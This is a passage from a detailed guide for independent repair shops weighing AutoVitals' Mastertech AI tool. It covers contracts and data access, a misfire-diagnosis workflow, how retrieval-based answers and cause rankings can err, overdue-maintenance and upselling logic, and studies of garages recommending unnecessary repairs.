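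Mastertech can show a carmaker's information only while AutoVitals has a license for it. If a carmaker raised its fee or ended the license, AutoVitals would have to absorb the cost, charge more or drop the make. Shops would have little protection, because AutoVitals provides the product "as is" and doesn't guarantee that its information is complete.

Many independent shops already have trouble getting data. Tekmetric reports that in a 2024 survey by the Auto Care Association, a trade group, 51% of independent shops said they send up to five vehicles a month to a dealer because of limits on vehicle data. The association estimates the cost to independent shops at $3.1 billion a year. The survey suggests that the problem is common, but it is weaker evidence that the problem is large, because "up to five" could mean only one and the association campaigns for right-to-repair laws.

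Independent shops' access to carmakers' service information depends partly on voluntary agreements. The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF) brings carmakers and independent repairers together. In its 2008 agreement, carmakers promised independent shops reasonably equivalent access to the service information their dealers get, according to slides in the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Accessing OE Service Information*. The information doesn't have to be free, and General Motors requires subscriptions for some of it. A technician who can't find a procedure in Mastertech or elsewhere can file a request with NASTF, which takes it up with the carmaker. Disputes can go to arbitration.

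Some jobs require more than instructions. Mastertech might display the procedure for programming a new key, but the technician also needs security codes, which carmakers release only to people NASTF has vetted. Twenty-one brands take part in NASTF's vetting program.

State law has gone further in a few places. Massachusetts voters approved a right-to-repair law in 2012, and in 2014 carmakers agreed to apply its main principles nationwide. Massachusetts voters extended the law to data that cars transmit wirelessly in 2020, and Maine voters approved a similar measure in 2023. The REPAIR Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, would require carmakers to give owners, and the shops they choose, access to repair information, tools and vehicle data. If it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A shop should check the bill's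 status then and not buy software on the assumption that it will pass.

Such laws would probably help Mastertech less than they help shops. They give shops the right to get a carmaker's information on fair terms, but generally not through whichever product they choose. A carmaker could sell shops subscriptions to its own website and still refuse to license the content to AutoVitals.

### How hard it is to leave

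AutoVitals has promised that shops can use either product alone, which addresses the worry that the new owner would force them to take both. The promise doesn't settle how easily a shop can drop either product.

The biggest obstacle is the contract. AutoVitals sells only 12-month and 24-month agreements, and a shop that doesn't want to renew must give written notice at least 30 days before the term ends. In return, AutoVitals fixes the price for the initial term. AutoVitals doesn't say whether these lengths apply to Mastertech on its own, but the Mastertech terms are written for shops that have signed the AutoVitals service agreement. At the invented price of $200 a month, a 24-month contract would commit a shop to $4,800.

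Under the Mastertech terms, a dissatisfied shop's only remedy is to stop using the product. A shop that stopped after three months might still owe fees for the remaining 21 months. By contrast, Autoflow advertises plans with no contract, and MECH AI lets customers cancel at any time.

AutoVitals records most sales calls and offers to review the recording if a customer believes a salesperson promised they could cancel at any time. Having that promise written into the agreement is easier than relying on a recording. The AutoVitals terms require disputes to go to binding arbitration in Delaware, but a shop can opt out in writing within 30 days of first agreeing to the terms.

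The data does less to tie a shop to Mastertech. Repair orders stay in the management system, so a shop that cancels keeps its own history. It loses access to the pooled repairs and possibly its past chats, since the terms contain no promise to export them. AutoVitals would be harder to replace because it holds the shop's inspections and sends customers reminders based on postponed work in their repair orders.

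The tab also makes it harder to change management systems. A shop that moved from Protractor to Tekmetric would lose the tab under the current rules, and moving can bring other costs, such as the data migration fees that Shop-Ware sometimes charges. Tekmetric's Repair Guide probably makes it even harder for a shop to switch, because it is part of the management system, while a shop can drop Mastertech without moving its repair orders.

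### Questions to settle before signing

- Can Mastertech read repair orders from our management system, and how many years back?
- Which of the makes we repair most often are missing or incomplete?
- Is the price per shop or per technician, and which current subscription could we cancel?
- Will AutoVitals train AI models on our repair orders, and does the main service agreement let it keep any data after we leave?
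- Can we have a trial or a 12-month term, with the right to cancel written into the agreement?
- Can we end the contract early if AutoVitals loses a major carmaker's license or if we change management systems?

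## Diagnosing a fault with Mastertech

Mastertech can suggest causes for a fault and find the carmaker's tests for them, but it can't examine the car. A technician still has to run the tests and decide what the results prove.

### From the complaint to a confirmed fix

The steps below follow the sedan with the misfire in cylinder 2. They combine ordinary workshop practice with the functions that AutoVitals advertises.

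1. Record the complaint and the trouble codes. The service advisor writes down when the car shakes: cold or warm, in gear or in park. The technician reads every code and saves the freeze-frame data, which are the engine readings from the moment the computer detected the fault. Clearing the codes erases them. The technician has to decide which codes matter, since some may date from a flat battery last winter. Fleets have a much worse version of this problem. Brian Silva of Uptake, quoted by S&P Global (2026), reviewed one with nearly 8,000 faults per vehicle a year, which he said AI could cut to 5 to 10 worth acting on.

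2. Identify the exact vehicle. The Mastertech tab needs a VIN, but the technician has to judge whether the car still matches it. A previous owner may have fitted a different engine, or the carmaker may have changed a part halfway through the model year. The labels on the engine and door frame usually settle it.

3. Ask the Mastertech chat. A useful question includes the codes, the conditions and any tests already done, such as "P0302, rough idle when warm, smooth above 2,000 rpm, plugs replaced last year. Which tests does the carmaker specify?" Car Curious' *The AI Driven Auto Repair Leader* gives shop owners similar advice about AI in general: better context can improve the results dramatically. The technician decides whether the suggested causes fit the symptoms. A cause that would affect all four cylinders is a poor explanation for a misfire in one.

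4. Open the carmaker's page. AutoVitals doesn't specify whether the chat links its answers to their sources. If there is no link, the technician can search Mastertech for the procedure by name. They then check that the page covers this engine and year, and take any figures from the page instead of the chat. If the page is a bulletin, they have to decide whether its conditions match, because many bulletins apply only to cars built between certain dates.

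5. Test. Before swapping the coils, the technician should decide what each result would mean. A change to P0303, a misfire in cylinder 3, would confirm a bad coil, while an unchanged P0302 would probably mean another cause. They also have to decide which test to do first and when to ask the customer for more diagnostic time. On the tablet, AutoVitals has a Smart Chat button that sends the advisor an alert about a particular job. That button belongs to the staff messaging system, not to the Mastertech chat.

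6. Repair the fault once the customer has approved the work. The technician should ask why the part failed. Oil leaking into the spark plug well can ruin a coil, and a new coil in the same well will fail too.

7. Verify the repair. The technician recreates the conditions in which the car shook and reads the codes again. An empty code list straight after clearing proves little, because the computer needs some driving to repeat its own checks. How much driving is enough is a judgment, and an intermittent fault needs more.

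8. Record the fix. "Replaced coil" shows only what the shop sold. "Misfire moved to cylinder 3 with coil; replaced coil; no misfires in 15-minute warm drive" shows why the technician blamed the coil and how they checked the repair. They must decide whether the evidence justifies calling it a confirmed fix. Other shops may rely on that record too, unless the shop has opted out of sharing.

### How Mastertech can produce an answer

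AutoVitals describes what Mastertech does for technicians, but not how it works internally. Besides plain-language search and the pooled repair orders, AutoVitals lists help with wiring diagrams and test sequences, and a search that covers bulletins whose text is inside images and PDFs. The explanation below is an inference from those functions and from how similar tools work.

The first job is to make the bulletins searchable. A scanned page is only a picture to a computer, so a search for "misfire" won't find it even if the word is in the title. Text-recognition software finds the areas of the picture that contain text, recognizes the characters and stores them as ordinary text, as Addepto's *Text Extraction from Images Using Machine Learning* explains. The software can make mistakes. If it misses a decimal point, a spark plug gap of 1.1 mm becomes 11 mm. A technician would notice that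 error, but might not notice a torque figure of 13 misread as 18.

Mastertech makes up to 30% more service information searchable in this way, according to an AI-written summary on the website Indigo. AutoVitals gives no percentage when it describes the same function, so a shop shouldn't rely on the number until the company confirms it and explains what it counted. The gain would be large if the figure refers to bulletins, but if it refers to words, the added text could be mostly legal notices and parts lists. "Up to" could also mean that the increase reached 30% for one carmaker and was much smaller for the others.

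Next, the software has to find the right passage. A customer might complain that the car "shudders at red lights", while the carmaker's term is "rough idle in gear". Search by meaning can match the two by using a model that converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

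A search for car repair information can't rely on similar meaning alone. The 2016 and 2017 versions of a procedure may be almost identical except for one torque figure, and a search engine that matches only by meaning barely distinguishes trouble code P0302 from P0303. A good tool would therefore use the VIN to exclude other vehicles first and match trouble codes exactly.

The software then adds the passages it found to the technician's question, and a language model writes an answer from both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *DTScribe* (2026) explains that giving a model relevant documents can reduce invented answers. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025) describes retrieval as a promising remedy for both invented answers and outdated knowledge.

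Even with retrieval, the model may fill a gap with a plausible figure from its general training if the search misses the right page. Seth Thorson, who owns five repair shops in Minnesota and Wisconsin, teaches other owners to guard against this in the chatbots they build. On the podcast Confessions of a Shop Owner, he described turning off web search so that a bot answering staff questions has to use the documents he gave it. If the answer isn't there, the bot should refer the employee to a manager. A shop can test Mastertech for invented figures by asking for the spark plug gap on a diesel engine, since diesels have no spark plugs and any number it gives would be made up.

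It is unclear how long tools will need this kind of search. *DTScribe* reports that retrieval is becoming outdated because even small language models can now take in very long documents. A model might then read the whole service manual for one car. But the software would still have to choose the right manual, and *DTScribe* also reports that models may overlook important details in long texts.

It is fairly safe to infer that Mastertech works roughly like this. Sonatus' *AI Technician Builder*, a tool for carmakers, openly combines language models with retrieval from factory service manuals and adds live data from the vehicle. AutoVitals doesn't mention live data for Mastertech, so the technician probably has to type in the codes and readings.

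How Mastertech helps with test sequences is less clear. A carmaker's test plan is a tree in which a technician might measure the voltage, then go to one step if it is low and another if it is normal. Mastertech might display the carmaker's tree, or it might have a language model write the steps. *The Impact of Large Language Models* cites researchers who used such models to extract troubleshooting trees from three industrial equipment manuals, with high coverage and precision. Three manuals are a small sample, and a missing branch could lead a technician to the wrong part, so the carmaker's own tree is safer to follow.

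### From past repairs to likely causes

Mastertech's ranking of likely causes, which its founder discussed on Gain Traction, could be a simple count of past repairs. Suppose the pool holds 20 closed repair orders for a one-cylinder misfire on the sedan's engine. Ten blame a clogged injector, six a failed coil and four a worn spark plug. The estimated probabilities are then 50%, 30% and 20%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

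Database software is better suited to this than a language model, because it can count 20 or 20,000 records exactly, while a language model asked for a percentage may produce one that only sounds right. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) proposes dividing the work between a probabilistic model and a language model. AutoVitals hasn't specified how Mastertech ranks causes or whether it displays percentages. If the chat gives one, the technician should ask how many repair orders it came from, and AutoVitals should be able to say whether database software counted them.

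The counts are only as accurate as the records behind them. Cummins' *Optimized Diagnostics explained* (2024) describes how the engine maker predicts failures from data collected by its service tools and by devices on the vehicle. Mastertech relies on what someone typed at the end of a job, possibly in a hurry because another car was waiting.

### Which test to do first

The most likely cause on a ranked list is often not the best one to test first, because some tests take much longer than others.

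Suppose that testing the injector (A) takes 30 minutes, swapping the coil (B) takes 6 and examining the spark plug (C) takes 10. The table compares two testing orders. In each, the technician stops after finding the fault.

| Actual fault | Probability | Minutes if tested B, C, A | Minutes if tested A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: injector | 50% | 46 | 30 |
| B: coil | 30% | 6 | 36 |
| C: spark plug | 20% | 16 | 46 |
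| Average, weighted by probability | | 28 | 35 |

Starting with the coil saves 7 minutes on average, even though the coil is less likely to be at fault than the injector. This order is slower for the half of the cars with a bad injector, but the time it saves on the others more than makes up for that.

Moving the coil test to the front of the order A, B, C adds 6 minutes for the 50% of cars with a bad injector, or 3 minutes on average across all cars. It saves 30 minutes for the 30% with a bad coil, or 9 minutes on average. The average diagnosis time therefore drops from 35 minutes to 29. Moving the plug test ahead of the injector test then adds 5 minutes on average and saves 6, reducing the average to 28.

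More generally, the rule is to divide each cause's probability by the time its test takes and start with the highest result. The coil scores 5 percentage points per minute (30% divided by 6 minutes), the plug 2 and the injector about 1.7.

The rule also shows how precise the probabilities need to be. Twenty repair orders are a small sample, and the injector's true share of faults could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. But the coil test should still come before the injector test unless the injector is more than five times as likely as the coil to be at fault. The choice between plug and injector is much closer, and the injector test should come first if the injector is more than three times as likely as the plug to be at fault. For that choice, the technician can reasonably go by the symptoms or by which parts are easier to reach.

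The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three parts is at fault, that every test is conclusive, and that a test takes the same time whenever the technician does it. It also assumes that they test the last suspect instead of blaming it by elimination. Real cars break all of these assumptions to some degree:

- On many engines the coil sits on top of the spark plug, so a technician who has just removed the coil can examine the plug in less than 10 minutes. That makes B, C, A even better.
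- Some coils fail only when hot. If the swap misses one bad coil in five, about 8% of the cars that pass the test still have a bad coil.
- Blaming the injector after the coil and plug pass, without testing it, would cut the average to 13 minutes. But a car with low compression, which isn't on the list, would get an injector it didn't need.

ALLDATA's *Everything you need for a more focused diagnostic workflow* advertises a tool that prioritizes likely causes, recommended tests and known fixes. A shop comparing it with Mastertech could ask both vendors whether their rankings account for how long each test takes. If they don't, the technician can divide each cause's likelihood by its test time by hand.

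### How the diagnosis goes wrong

The most damaging errors in the repair data are repairs that replaced a part without fixing the fault. Keith Perkins, who runs a shop in Tulsa and a mobile service for about 1,700 other shops, said on Confessions of a Shop Owner that he has worked on cars for 20 years but has been "fixing them for about 10". Before that, he said, he was installing parts, and the cars left and didn't come back.

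A car that doesn't return may not have been fixed, since its owner may have gone to another shop, sold it or put up with the shake. Suppose 100 sedans come in with the misfire, and 40 of them have a bad coil. The shops fit new coils to 70 cars, including those 40, and repair the other 30 correctly. If every closed order in the pool counts as a successful repair, coils will appear to cause 70% of the misfires when the true share is 40%. If the 30 misdiagnosed cars come back and get the right repair, the pool will hold 130 orders and the coils' share will fall to 54%. It will reach 40% only if someone removes the 30 failed coil repairs.

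AutoVitals may find it hard to remove failed repairs from the data. It strips VINs from the records that shops share, so it would have to match each comeback to the earlier repair before removing the VINs, or keep some other identifier. It hasn't said whether it does either. The error could also grow. If Mastertech recommends coils, shops will fit more of them, and their repair orders will make coils look like an even more likely fix.

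The shop that made the mistake will usually discover it when the same car returns with the same code. Other shops may notice that the suggested coil keeps passing the swap test. Perkins checked more directly by putting the faulty part back on a car he had repaired that day, after work, and driving it to study the readings, then refitting the new part and comparing. If the fault returns with the old part and disappears with the new one, the old part was very probably the cause. The check is practical with a coil, which is quick to refit, but would rarely be worthwhile with a part that takes hours to reach.

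For a rare car, the pool may contain only two matching repairs. If both were coils, a simple count gives a 100% probability that the coil is bad. Laplace's rule, a standard correction, adds one imaginary record for each possible cause. With three possible causes, it lowers the coil's probability to 60%, whereas 20 coil repairs out of 20 would give 91%. If a confident ranking doesn't show the number of repairs behind it, or uses records from a different engine, the technician should give the carmaker's test plan more weight.

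A wiring diagram for the wrong version of a car can look correct on the screen. The mismatch shows up at the car, where the wire is green instead of blue or the connector has six pins instead of eight. The technician should then stop and check the VIN and production date, because applying voltage to the wrong pin can destroy a control unit. Vendors have worked on this problem for years. In Work Truck's *Mitchell 1’s ProDemand Now Includes VIN Entry and New Quote Feature* (2013), Mitchell 1's Ben Johnson said that as vehicles became more complex, technicians found it harder to be sure they had identified them correctly.

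An invented specification is more dangerous, because the technician may have nothing on the car to check it against. If the chat gives a tightening torque that is too high, the first sign may be a stripped thread. The technician can catch the error earlier by looking up the figure on the carmaker's page. Asking the chat again is a weaker check, because the model can repeat its mistake, though two different answers prove that at least one is wrong. If the figure came from a scanned bulletin, the technician should look at the original image, because the searchable text may contain the error too.

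Even a careful technician can miss a second fault after fixing the first. Suppose the sedan has both a bad coil and an air leak in the intake manifold. The coil swap works as expected and a new coil cures the misfire in cylinder 2, but the car still idles badly. A technician who checks only for P0302 will return the car too early. The rough idle, or a new code for a lean fuel mixture, shows that the job isn't finished.

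General Motors' diagnostic software groups related trouble codes into one procedure and leads the technician through it with yes-or-no questions. GM TechLink's *Guided Diagnostics* recommends selecting all the current codes so that the software can consider every fault. The technician can separate the codes again later. A technician using Mastertech can do something similar by giving the chat the full list of codes and asking which could share a cause. They should be ready to split the list up again, because two codes can appear together by coincidence.

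Repair orders are also harder to interpret when a shop replaces two parts at once. If it always fits new plugs along with a coil, only the technician's note about the coil swap can show which part cured the misfire.

### What experienced technicians think

Scott Brown of Diagnostic Network believes AI can help technicians at every level. His company has tried out an AI tool that questions customers and suggests repairs. According to Auto Service World, he said AI could get an apprentice or mid-level technician started on the right path, and that even the best technicians could use some guidance when a car arrives with a huge number of codes. He also said most of the highly skilled technicians who saw the project didn't believe it would work, and he thought they felt threatened.

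They may have had better reasons than that. Tilak Kasturi, whose company Predii sells AI to the repair industry, warned on the same panel that these tools aren't meant for specialized knowledge and "can take you to the wrong path". He added that a company can tune them with industry data, but this takes expertise. His warning carries some weight because his business gives him a reason to be optimistic. It applies less to a tool that retrieves the carmaker's procedure for the right car than to a general chatbot answering from its training data.

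Other technicians worry about the effect on their skills. Bob Ward, a reader who commented on the article, argued that technicians already use diagnostic websites to do their work for them and learn nothing from it. He connected this with flat-rate pay, under which a technician is paid a standard number of hours for each job, however long it takes. Thorson, who teaches other shop owners to build AI tools, also worries that people who let AI answer for them may stop thinking.

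Flat-rate pay probably makes the problem worse. It rewards a technician for fitting the suggested part and moving on, and pays nothing extra for a second test drive or a careful note. While on flat-rate pay, Perkins spent two unpaid hours every weekday evening for four and a half years going back over cars he had already fixed, but few technicians will do that. A shop that wants reliable records could pay technicians to spend a few minutes on each diagnostic job checking the repair and writing notes.

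Brown is probably right that less experienced technicians have the most to gain, but they are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer. A master technician who reads that a vacuum leak explains a misfire in one cylinder will want to know where the leak is, while an apprentice may start replacing hoses without locating it first.

A shop can get much of the benefit of Mastertech while still training apprentices to diagnose faults. Before opening the chat, the apprentice writes down two likely causes and a test for each, then compares this list with Mastertech's. Before anyone orders a part, the apprentice shows a senior technician the carmaker's page and the test result. If the apprentice's list was better, the senior technician should find out why before relying on the chat for the next misfire.

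## Finding overdue maintenance and writing the estimate

While the technician traces the misfire, the service advisor can check which scheduled services the sedan has missed. The check is mostly subtraction, so mistakes tend to come from the service records and the choice of maintenance schedule.

### When a service is overdue

A service is due when the miles or months since the last one reach the carmaker's interval, whichever comes first. Suppose the carmaker recommends a new engine air filter every 30,000 miles, and a sedan with 62,000 miles had its last recorded change at 28,000. The filter was due at 58,000, so it is 4,000 miles overdue. But if another garage changed the filter at 50,000 and no record exists, the next change isn't due until 80,000.

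Time limits matter most for cars that are rarely driven. The nine-year-old sedan has averaged about 6,900 miles a year, so it took almost five years to cover the 34,000 miles since that filter change. By mileage, the filter came due about seven months ago. If the carmaker also sets a limit of 36 months, it came due nearly two years ago.

A service with no record at all, such as the sedan's transmission fluid change, is harder to judge. Suppose the carmaker wants it every 60,000 miles. If nobody has ever changed the fluid, the service is 2,000 miles overdue. If a previous owner had it changed at 45,000 miles, the next change is 43,000 miles away. The advisor should ask the customer before putting it on the estimate.

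Many carmakers publish two schedules, one for normal use and a shorter one for severe use. Severe use often includes repeated short trips, long idling, towing, dusty roads and extreme temperatures, though each carmaker defines it differently. If the severe interval for the sedan's filter is 15,000 miles, the filter was due at 43,000 and is 19,000 miles overdue instead of 4,000. A shop that puts every car on the severe schedule would sell twice as many of these filters and could still cite the carmaker's schedule. The software can't determine which schedule applies, because that depends on how the customer drives.

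| Question for the customer | What the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Has anyone else serviced the car, and do you have the receipt? | Work done elsewhere can look overdue |
| How long is your usual trip? | Many short trips may call for the severe schedule |
| Do you tow, or drive on dusty roads? | Either may shorten the interval for fluids or filters |
| Roughly how many miles do you drive in a year? | Shows whether the limit in months or in miles will come first |
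| How long do you plan to keep the car? | May affect what the customer wants to postpone, but not what is due |

The advisor should write the answers in the repair order, or a colleague will have to ask again next year.

AutoVitals lists the sources that Mastertech uses to find overdue services, but not the rule it applies. The company doesn't specify how Mastertech chooses between normal and severe schedules or what happens when a record is missing. Tekmetric's *Recommended Jobs* gives more detail about a similar feature, which Tekmetric is preparing for shops on its Scale plan. For each type of job, the shop chooses the carmaker's interval, its own interval or the shorter of the two.

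In Tekmetric's example, Honda's interval for an Accord's cabin air filter is 15,000 miles and the shop's is 20,000, so the "Shortest" setting uses Honda's. If the shop's interval were 10,000 miles, the setting would use that instead, and the shop would recommend six filters over 60,000 miles where Honda's schedule calls for four. Tekmetric suggests "Shortest" because some cars have no carmaker's interval for a job, and the software might then recommend nothing. That is a fair reason to have a fallback, but the setting also overrides carmaker intervals that are longer than the shop's.

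Tekmetric shops can also load ready-made intervals, including a set from BG, which sells fluids and additives for this kind of maintenance and earns more when shops change fluids more often. A shop considering Mastertech should ask to see, next to each overdue item, the interval used and who set it.

The odometer reading can also be wrong. According to *Customize a vehicle's service interval for regular maintenance*, AutoVitals' older service reminders use an estimate of a car's mileage between visits. AutoVitals assumes 13,000 miles a year for new customers and recalculates the figure at later visits. After a year, the estimate for the sedan would be about 6,100 miles too high, enough to make a service look overdue when it isn't. AutoVitals doesn't say whether Mastertech uses estimated mileage, so the advisor should enter the reading from the dashboard. AutoVitals' *2026 Release Notes* (2026)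 list an odometer edit button among June's changes, which makes a mistyped reading easier to correct.

The car's maintenance reminder is useful but not conclusive. Mazda, for example, lets the driver set the maintenance period, and the warning light comes on when less than 600 miles or 15 days remain. If someone set a shorter period than Mazda recommends, the light will come on early.

### Services that sell together

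AutoVitals says Mastertech also suggests related services that are "commonly sold together". The company doesn't explain how Mastertech identifies them, but the simplest method is to count how often services appear together on past repair orders.

In an invented set of 1,000 orders, brake pads appear in 200, rotors (the discs that the pads grip) in 150, and both in 120. Rotors therefore appear in 60% of pad jobs, compared with 15% of all orders. Dividing 60 by 15 gives 4, a ratio that analysts call lift. If pad and rotor jobs were unrelated, only about 30 orders would include both.

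The comparison with all orders matters because some services are common in all kinds of orders. Suppose oil changes appear in 500 of the 1,000 orders and in 100 of the 200 pad jobs. A tool that counted only pad jobs would rank oil changes just behind rotors. But oil changes appear in half of both groups, so worn pads are no reason to suggest one.

Even a high lift measures what shops sold, which may differ from what the cars needed. Suppose that 70 of the 120 cars with new rotors had old ones that were too thin or badly damaged. The other 50 went to shops that replace rotors with every set of pads. Those shops may have a decent reason, such as avoiding complaints about noise, but their orders look the same as the others. So 35% of pad jobs needed rotors, but the tool would report 60%. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out customers who needed rotors but declined them.

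As with coils and misfires, the suggestions can then inflate the percentages they are based on. If advisors add rotors to half of the 80 pad jobs that would otherwise have gone without, the share of pad jobs that include rotors rises from 60% to 80%, even though rotors aren't wearing any faster. Pooling orders from many shops wouldn't fix this, because the pool would include all of their habits.

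A technician can settle the question for one car by measuring the rotor and comparing the result with the minimum thickness, which is usually marked on the part. Other pairings make sense for reasons other than wear. On some engines the water pump sits behind the timing belt, so replacing both at once saves the customer from paying for the same disassembly twice. An advisor who can't give a reason for a suggested service should leave it off the estimate.

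### Turning recommendations into an estimate

Mastertech drafts estimates from past repair orders, which are a good guide to the parts a job usually takes but not to current prices. The advisor has to check the prices and use the VIN to confirm that each part fits the vehicle.

Estimating labor takes more care when jobs overlap. Suppose a guide lists 1.2 hours for front pads and 1.5 hours for front rotors, and both times include removing the wheels and brake calipers. Doing the jobs together might take 1.7 hours, but adding the two entries gives 2.7, which would overcharge the customer by $150 at the illustrative rate of $150 an hour. A draft estimate copied from an old order for both jobs could have the right labor time, but it would repeat the overcharge if the shop had made the same mistake on that order.

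In Tekmetric's version, a shop can link each recommendation to a saved job, so one click adds the labor, parts and price. This saves typing, but it also makes a doubtful recommendation look finished, because it has a price and the same formatting as everything else.

Drafts could improve pricing by making it more consistent between customers. *Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2013) reports a field experiment in which callers asked repair shops for quotes, and the shops changed their prices according to how well informed the caller seemed. *Gender price gaps and competition* (Machelett, 2019) found that US repair shops quoted women 2% more than men, a difference of just over $9. The gap disappeared when women signaled that they could easily shop around, and it was smaller where more repair shops were nearby. A draft that applies the same hours and parts prices to everyone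 leaves less room for such differences, unless the advisor then adjusts the total to suit the customer.

### How Otto Notes explains the work

Customers have to understand a recommendation before deciding on it, but technicians' notes are often only a word or two. AutoVitals' Otto Notes tool rewrites those notes, but it isn't part of Mastertech, and AutoVitals hasn't announced a link between the two.

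To rewrite a customer note with Otto Notes, a service advisor or manager clicks an icon above the note on Today's Vehicle Page. The new version usually appears within five seconds and is based on the note's text, inspection section, topic and status. AutoVitals says it trained Otto on its own educational videos, which cover more than fifty common service needs. Under its guidelines, notes should explain why a condition matters, cover safety, performance and the life of the car, and avoid "alarmist or high-pressure language".

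In AutoVitals' example, a technician enters "cracked" for a serpentine belt, the long belt that drives parts such as the alternator. Otto writes an explanation of what the belt does, why cracks matter and what could happen if the customer ignores them. The advisor can edit the text, generate another version or go back to the technician's note.

AutoVitals' *Introducing Otto Notes* promises that rewrites use only the information provided, with no "assumptions or invented details". The belt example doesn't quite fit that promise, since Otto turned one word into a description of possible consequences. AutoVitals probably means that Otto adds general facts about belts but no new facts about this belt. The advisor should check that a rewrite which mentions the general fact that worn belts can break doesn't also claim "your belt is close to breaking", which the technician never found.

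Otto can't make that judgment because AutoVitals doesn't send it the full inspection or any vehicle details. This protects the customer's privacy, but a belt with two hairline cracks could get the same explanation as a belt with a missing rib if the technician wrote "cracked" for both. Otto Notes also doesn't work on the separate fields for measurements, so a technician who wants the customer to see that the brake pads are down to 3 mm should type the figure into the note.

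If a note has too little detail, Otto may reply "Not enough information provided" and leave the text unchanged. A shop that worries about wording can turn the feature off. AutoVitals holds the shop responsible for the accuracy of the final note, which is right because only the shop has seen the car.

The rule against alarmist language covers tone, so a calm, well-written note can still recommend a belt the car doesn't need, and may persuade more customers than a clumsy one. AutoVitals is open about the commercial purpose and promised "more approved work" in its launch announcement.

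### The seller also diagnoses the need

Economists call car repair a credence good, meaning that customers often can't tell whether they needed it, even after paying. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) distinguishes two ways a seller can exploit this. Overprovision is replacing a filter that only needed cleaning, while overcharging is cleaning the filter and billing for a new one. Mastertech could directly affect overprovision because it suggests what to sell.

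AutoVitals advertises that Mastertech will help a shop "sell more overdue services". A customer whose brake fluid change is three years late benefits from hearing about it, and the shop benefits from doing the work. Their interests diverge when it's unclear whether a service is overdue, because the shop earns nothing by deciding that it can wait. Shops also buy these tools with sales in mind. According to Ratchet+Wrench, Euro Car Doctor's goal was to find more maintenance to sell instead of only fixing urgent problems.

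Henry Schneider, an economist then in graduate school, tested how garages behave when the customer already knows what is wrong with the car. Mechanics at the Automobile Protection Association (APA), a Canadian consumer group, fully inspected his father's old Subaru station wagon and taught him to create two obvious faults. He then took the car to 40 garages, each time with a loose battery cable and some of the coolant drained. Working from a memorized script, he told every garage that the car sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection.

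Only 27 of the 40 garages told Schneider about the loose cable, and only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs the car plainly didn't need, such as a new starter motor or battery. Schneider judged that about 20% of the garages deserved a passing grade, according to a New York Times column that Naked Capitalism's *Quelle Surprise! Experts Give Self-Serving Diagnoses* (2007) quotes.

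Missed work was more common than overselling, though the result is usually cited as evidence of overselling. Twenty-nine garages failed to report the coolant problem, nearly three times the number that recommended an unnecessary repair. A checklist that makes the technician look at the coolant every time would address the more common problem. The experiment also can't separate dishonesty from incompetence, since a mechanic who overlooks the cable may sincerely blame the starter.

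Schneider also tested whether garages are more careful when they hope for repeat business, by appearing at some as a one-time customer and at others as a likely regular. The prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the diagnosis or repair advice. Rasch and Waibel (2015) report in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market* that he also found garages with more free capacity were more likely to recommend a repair. A list of overdue services doesn't depend on how busy the shop is, but an advisor may present more of it to the customer when business is slow.

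The APA's own tests gave similar results. In one, its researchers replaced all the fluids and filters in a van with a loose battery cable, then took it to 51 Canadian shops. Auto Service World reports that 25 shops passed, 11 failed to correct the problem and 15 charged for unnecessary work. The bill for checking the van and tightening one cable ranged from nothing to $1,240. In a smaller test with the television program W5, the APA took two cars to 19 randomly selected garages. Six found and tightened the cable, while nine recommended or carried out unnecessary work, according to CTV News.

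False billing appears to be rarer in German data. Rasch and Waibel used undercover tests by ADAC, Germany's largest automobile club. A garage counted as overcharging if it billed for more repairs than it had made, and only 6 of 124 garages (about 5%) did. Overcharging was more common among garages in financial trouble and those near a highway, where fewer customers return, and less common where there were many competitors within ten kilometers. With only six cases, these patterns are tentative. The 5% isn't comparable with Schneider's 25%, because a garage that fits an unnecessary starter and bills for it correctly doesn't count as overcharging.

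All of these experiments used faults that the researchers had planted. There is less evidence on routine maintenance, which Mastertech's overdue list covers. When undercover shoppers from Consumers' Checkbook called shops in seven metropolitan areas for prices on maintenance jobs, some shops proposed unnecessary work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). After state investigators posed as customers who wanted an oil change, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General reported that most companies behaved honestly and that the others would pay penalties. AARP, an organization for older Americans, warns that garages sometimes replace transmission fluid, spark plugs and air filters that are still usable, and the sedan's advisor is about to recommend some of these items.

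The experiments show that unnecessary recommendations are common enough for customers to be wary, but they don't show how common they are at an average shop today. Several of the tests are old, and a car that sometimes won't start gives a mechanic an unusually easy excuse to sell a battery.

AI could also increase the number of sales pitches a customer receives. Consumer Reports' *How Car Dealerships Are Using AI to Upsell Service* describes demonstration calls in which an AI voice agent politely offered an alternative whenever a customer gave a reason for declining an appointment. In its roadmap for the year, AutoVitals (2026) promised something milder, a new customer messaging system that can select customers by overdue maintenance, declined work or total spending. Unless a shop checks its records before using the overdue filter, it will text people about work they had done elsewhere.

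### How far customers can check the advice

Defenders of these tools reasonably reply that a recommendation that cites the carmaker's schedule and comes with a photo is easier to check than a mechanic's word. Michael Crossen, who manages auto testing at Consumer Reports, advises owners to pay only for the scheduled services in the owner's manual, which is also online. If a shop suggests something extra, he says, the owner should ask why, because there may be a valid reason.

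Rasch and Waibel use an economic model that shows why cheap checking matters. Customers get a second opinion when the expected saving is greater than the cost of getting one. Suppose that 50 of 100 customers need a major repair and 50 need a minor one, and that garages wrongly recommend the major repair to one in five of those who need the minor one. Then 60 customers hear that they need the major repair, and for 10 of them it isn't true. If the major repair costs $600 more, a customer who hears that recommendation can expect to save:

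10/60 × 4/5 × $600 = $80

The 4/5 is the chance that the second garage is honest. A second opinion isn't worth getting if it costs more than $80 in fees and lost time, so many customers will accept the first opinion, and garages know it. Looking up a service interval in the manual takes five minutes, so it's worth doing even when the likely saving is small.

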